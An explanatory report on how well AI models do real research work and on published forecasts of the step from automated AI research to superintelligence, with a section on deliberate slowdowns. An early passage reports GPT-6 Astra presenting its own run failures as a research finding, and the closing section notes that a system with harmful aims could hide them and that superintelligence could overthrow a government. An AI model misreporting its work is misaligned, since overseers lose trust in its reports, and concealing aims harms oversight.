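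In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's researchers graded the results against the standards they apply to their colleagues. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may just have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it.

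The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1, after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphics, put far too much information into a chart, while a human designer's version was simple. But it did well enough at basic charts that Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

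Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a serious weakness in a system that had to choose its own training data.

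The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores suggests that benchmarks miss much of what matters in this kind of work. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what its user wants. OpenAI's records of tasks its staff give to AI also show much weaker results than benchmarks would predict. But Epoch's test is small and covers one research institute, and Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable.

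AI is also improving at work far from programming. The Remote Labor Index covers many more kinds of work than Epoch's test. When the index came out, the best agent did 2.5% of the projects at least as well as a professional. Within eight months, Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The gain came in fields such as video, audio and architecture, where developers have no simple way to check the results. But the model still did worse than a professional on about five projects out of six.

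Robotics offers some of the most direct evidence that skills transfer. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 is much better than the company's earlier models at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots. General training clearly carries over to robotics to a significant degree. However, beating other AI systems in robotics doesn't require much skill, and a model can practise in simulation any number of times, which it can't do with a drug trial or a company's ten-year plan.

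## Published estimates of the length of the step

According to the AI Futures Project, forecasters have done less work on how fast AI will improve after it automates AI research than on when AGI will arrive. Most of the detailed estimates come from two small groups, the AI Futures Project itself and Forethought. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a forecast in April 2025 and have revised it several times. Lifland gave some of the later figures in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026). At Forethought, Davidson and Houlden simulated how far software would improve if the supply of chips stayed fixed (*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, 2025).

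| Forecaster | Date | From | To | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | Less than a year |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | AGI | Superintelligence | Less than a year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Median about 1 year, 80% interval from 3 months to over 70 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | August 2025 | AI that does all AI research | No fixed end | About 60% chance of at least 3 years of progress within a year, about 20% for at least 10 years |
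| Lifland, for the AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 years |
| Lifland, on AXRP | 2026 | Automated coder | Top-expert level in every field | Median 1.25 years |
| Lifland, on AXRP | 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Median 2 years, 20% chance of more than about 10 |

Only the two oldest estimates start at AGI, and both were personal judgements. Lifland's two medians from 2026 suggest that getting from automated coding to expert level in every field would take more than half of a typical takeoff, and that getting from there to superintelligence would probably take less than a year. He also thinks a much longer takeoff is quite possible.

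### How the AI 2027 forecast works

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next with no help from AI and no new chips. They then divide that time by how much AI speeds up the research, and the speed-up grows along the way.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the whole job of a superhuman AI researcher, so the step from one to the other takes no time. Otherwise, people might have to build new practice environments, which would take about two years, or about five if training in them needed much more compute. They might also have to solve a scientific problem, such as how to learn from less data, which would take about five years too. Combining these cases gives a median of four years if the step takes any time.

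They estimate that a superhuman coder makes software progress five times as fast as people alone would, and a superhuman AI researcher 25 times as fast. For the second figure, they imagine a company whose researchers all work 30 times faster. Each researcher then has a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of work, which they think cuts what an hour achieves to 22% of what it was, so progress becomes about seven times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers triples that, and making them all as good as the best one multiplies it by 2.5. They then roughly halve the result, to 26, because copies of one model share blind spots. A second method, which relies on a survey of five current and former employees of AI companies, gives 24. A third multiplies guesses for separate sources of speed and gives 417, which they rejected because it felt too high.

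If the speed-up grows steadily from 5 to 25 over the four years of human work, the first of those years takes AI about 2 months, the second 1.3, the third 0.9 and the last 0.6. The total is 4.8 months, or 0.4 years. The general formula is:

calendar time = (H / v₁) × (1 − v₁/v₂) / ln(v₂/v₁)

Here H is the time people would need alone, v₁ is the speed-up at the start and v₂ is the speed-up at the end. The table applies the formula to all three steps.

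| Step | Time for people alone | Speed-up | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.4 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

These figures match the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, except that the simulation's median for the first step is 0.3 years, because 15% of the runs skip that step. Together, the three steps take about ten months, compared with 118 years of human research. The median for the whole route is longer, about a year, because some runs spend decades on one step.

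The later rows depend heavily on the first. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that about ten years of research produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that five more produce one as good as its best. Closing that gap therefore multiplies the total research by 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, and the difference is the 19 years they estimate. If the gap between the median and the best researcher took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years. By the last step, their 80% interval for the time people would need without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million.

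The estimate depends just as much on the assumed speed-ups. If every speed-up after the first were 2.5 times smaller, the three steps would take about 1.7 years instead of ten months. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch, working on the same questions, expected slower progress and estimated 0.55 years for the first step and one year for the second.

### Why the forecast became slower

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this method with a model that lets the supply of chips grow and tracks "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The new model has a slower median takeoff. It gives a 38% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes no longer than the old median of about a year.

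The main reason is a less optimistic estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. In the old model, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model, with Lifland's median inputs, each doubling would take 20% more time than the one before if better taste were the only source of improvement. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take about three months in the old model and 26 in the new one. But in 38% of the new model's simulations, better taste alone is still enough to make each doubling faster than the last, and in 17% the doubling times shrink at least as quickly as in the old model.

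Growing compute also makes very slow takeoffs less likely. Lifland raised the chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence in under three years from the model's 43% to 60%, largely because the model leaves out what AI could do for chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year only from 26% to 30%.

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project added the time needed for training runs to its model, which made takeoff somewhat slower again. One of its forecasters then adjusted the model's results for the step from automated coder to expert level in every field. In a quarter of the simulations he set a minimum of six months, in case the model had missed work that has to happen in sequence. He also capped many of the longest takeoffs at two, five or ten years, because AI would probably speed up chip production.

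### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden start from AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each working 30 times as fast, and assume the company gets no more chips. The result depends mostly on three inputs: how much software progress speeds up at first, the returns to research effort (r), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

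Their median estimate for the initial speed-up is eightfold, with a range from 2 to 32. Most of their methods gave higher numbers, between 10 and 28. They chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

For r, they start with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. They raise it to about 4 because better software also makes AI more capable and because post-training adds further gains. They then lower it to 1.2 because researchers would have no new chips for experiments, couldn't discover new methods by moving to larger scales, and would have fewer easy gains left. The final figure is only slightly above the threshold of 1, and each correction is large enough to determine whether r is above or below it.

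The distance to the limits is the least certain of the three. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training such an AI takes 10²⁸ operations, while a person learns with about 10²⁴, so matching human learning efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain. Further gains are possible because people take in little data for the size of their brains, and an expert spends only part of each day learning about the job. Davidson and Houlden put the total gain at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit.

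With middle values for all the inputs, the simulation works as follows. Software has recently doubled in quality about every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to 11 days. The next few are slightly shorter. After about seven doublings r drops below 1, and each one starts to take longer than the last. It takes about 11 months to complete 24 doublings, which is six years of software progress at the old pace. Since software accounts for about half of AI progress in their model, this equals three years of AI progress overall. (A doubling here is any improvement worth as much to research as twice the number of AI researchers, so 24 of them correspond to only about a thousandfold gain in effective compute.)

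Taken together, the simulations give about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 40% chance of that much within four months. The chances of at least ten years of progress are about 20% within one year and 10% within four months. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either an implausibly distant limit to progress or a completely new kind of AI.

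These results don't include a date for superintelligence, but Davidson and Houlden make a rough comparison with *AI 2027*. They estimate that the superintelligence in that scenario is about ten years of progress beyond their starting point, so their model gives roughly a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the *AI 2027* median. Even three years of progress would be a lot. They compare it to the difference between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, but starting from AI that already matches top experts in AI research.

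The simulation holds the supply of chips fixed, which makes its estimate conservative, because companies would keep installing chips they had already ordered. But it also assumes that labour and compute aren't complements, which rules out a ceiling on the speed of research and makes the fastest results more likely.

### Which inputs cause most of the spread

The table uses Davidson and Houlden's equations to show how long three years' worth of progress would take under different assumptions. It assumes the limit is ten years' worth of progress away and keeps their other inputs at the middle values.

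| Initial speed-up | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 | r = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 26 years | 3.7 years | 11 months |
| 8 times | 6.5 years | 11 months | 2.8 months |
| 32 times | 19 months | 2.7 months | 3 weeks |

All the values in the table lie within Davidson and Houlden's ranges. At an r of 0.4, the bottom of their range, the same progress would take thousands of years without new chips. Doubling the initial speed-up halves every time in the table, while changes in r have a much larger effect when r is low. Two people who both expect AI to make research eight times as fast when it takes over the research could therefore disagree by years about how long the progress would take, if they assume different values of r.

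The AI Futures Project's revisions also depended mostly on whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI does the research, although its model measures this through research taste. Whether compute is fixed or growing matters most for the slow outcomes. In the table, a low r with no new chips leads to a very long wait, but a company with a growing supply of chips would reach superintelligence much sooner.

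In the AI Futures Project's model, an early automated coder tends to go with a fast takeoff, because the same assumptions produce both. Kokotajlo suspects that the takeoff could also be extremely fast if AI takes many more years to automate research, because AI companies will have far more chips by then.

### Dates are not lengths

Most public forecasts give a date for AGI or superintelligence, so they give little information about the time between them. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He calls this superintelligence, but it is closer to AGI in the sense used here, so his date marks the start of the step.

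Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts depend on both when a takeoff starts and how fast it goes. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%, according to Dwarkesh Patel. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he probably doesn't expect a takeoff to start before 2029, and his 20% would be low even if he expected a rapid one.

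Other dates cover only the automation of AI research. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that his median for full automation in July 2026 was the end of 2028. He had already moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's simpler model has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and puts more than 99% automation in late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, even though the model includes neither full automation of coding nor superhuman research taste.

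Surveys and forecasting platforms often ask about dates too. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 when it was defined as machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 when it was defined as machines being able to fully automate every occupation. The 69-year gap between answers to nearly the same question suggests that most of the academics had not thought much about it. The project also cites a combined forecast from the online forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold that gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

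Subtracting one median date from another doesn't give the median length of the step. On AXRP, Lifland put the automated coder at about 2032 and expert-level AI at about 2035, yet his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. The two figures can differ because the start could come very late and the step could take very long. For example, suppose automated coding is equally likely to arrive in 1, 5 or 20 years, and the next step is equally likely to take 6 months, 1 year or 10 years. The median start is 5 years away and the median length is 1 year. If the two are independent, the median finish is 11 years away, rather than the 6 you get by adding the medians.

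### How past forecasts have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

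Some of the errors were large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI solved one in autumn 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he also predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September of that year.

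Forecasts over shorter periods were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median prediction of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, when the best score was 40.7%. The median prediction was 12.6 points too low for a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

These results are a good reason to take early dates for AGI seriously, but they are weak evidence about the length of the step. Todd scored predictions about benchmarks, revenue and the use of AI at work, and nobody can yet score a prediction about what happens after AI takes over AI research. Forecasters who expected AGI too late did not necessarily expect too slow a takeoff. They missed by the most in mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic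 output or employment by now.

*AI 2027* has been one of the more accurate forecasts so far. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has progressed at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. If the takeoff were slower by the same proportion, a one-year step would take about 1.1 to 1.4 years, a small change compared with the effect of r. But that estimate covers only the period before AI takes over research, which is easier to predict.

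Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On one question about a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever the result. This makes the very wide intervals in the *AI 2027* forecast look more reasonable, and people who quote only its one-year median leave out that uncertainty.

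### If people slow AI down on purpose

The detailed models assume that nobody deliberately slows the research. The AI Futures Project said in mid-2026 that its forecasts are for AI that develops as fast as is technically feasible. Davidson and Houlden likewise leave out any pause to check that a system is safe or to help people understand it.

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows AI down, according to Dwarkesh Patel's summary of his view, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano wants developers to pause work on frontier algorithms until their security and alignment methods are ready. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and chip controls in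 his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", with a caveat about China. China rejected the proposal, according to a news report listed by Shapira in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

A deliberate slowdown could change the length of the step more than most technical inputs. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that describes what its writers think should happen, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the plan pauses AI at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. With that pause, the step from AGI to superintelligence would take around five years.

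The plan's writers give the deal, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. If such a deal ruled out a takeoff of less than a year, Lifland's 30% estimate for one would fall to between 24% and 29%. This would change the overall forecast only modestly, unless a slowdown becomes much more likely.

One objection is that a rival could ignore the agreement. Kokotajlo's team replies that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect, and that inspection equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new centre. A secret project using smuggled chips would be too small to keep up. This answers the technical part of the objection, but it doesn't give either government a reason to sign.

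Others think it is too early to pause. The tagline of Dwarkesh Patel's episode with Erdil and Kokotajlo is "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." On this view, governments would use the extra time badly because they haven't yet seen what AI can do. Kokotajlo wants years rather than months because a system with harmful aims could hide them, so developers can't rely on quick tests to find every fault.

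A pause could also make the eventual takeoff faster. Chip factories would keep running while research slowed, and if the agreement collapsed, Kokotajlo expects companies might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take about two and a half years to grow tenfold and five to grow a hundredfold. His plan therefore requires countries to destroy data centres built after the agreement if the agreement breaks down. A pause that covered only algorithms would need a similar rule for the same reason.
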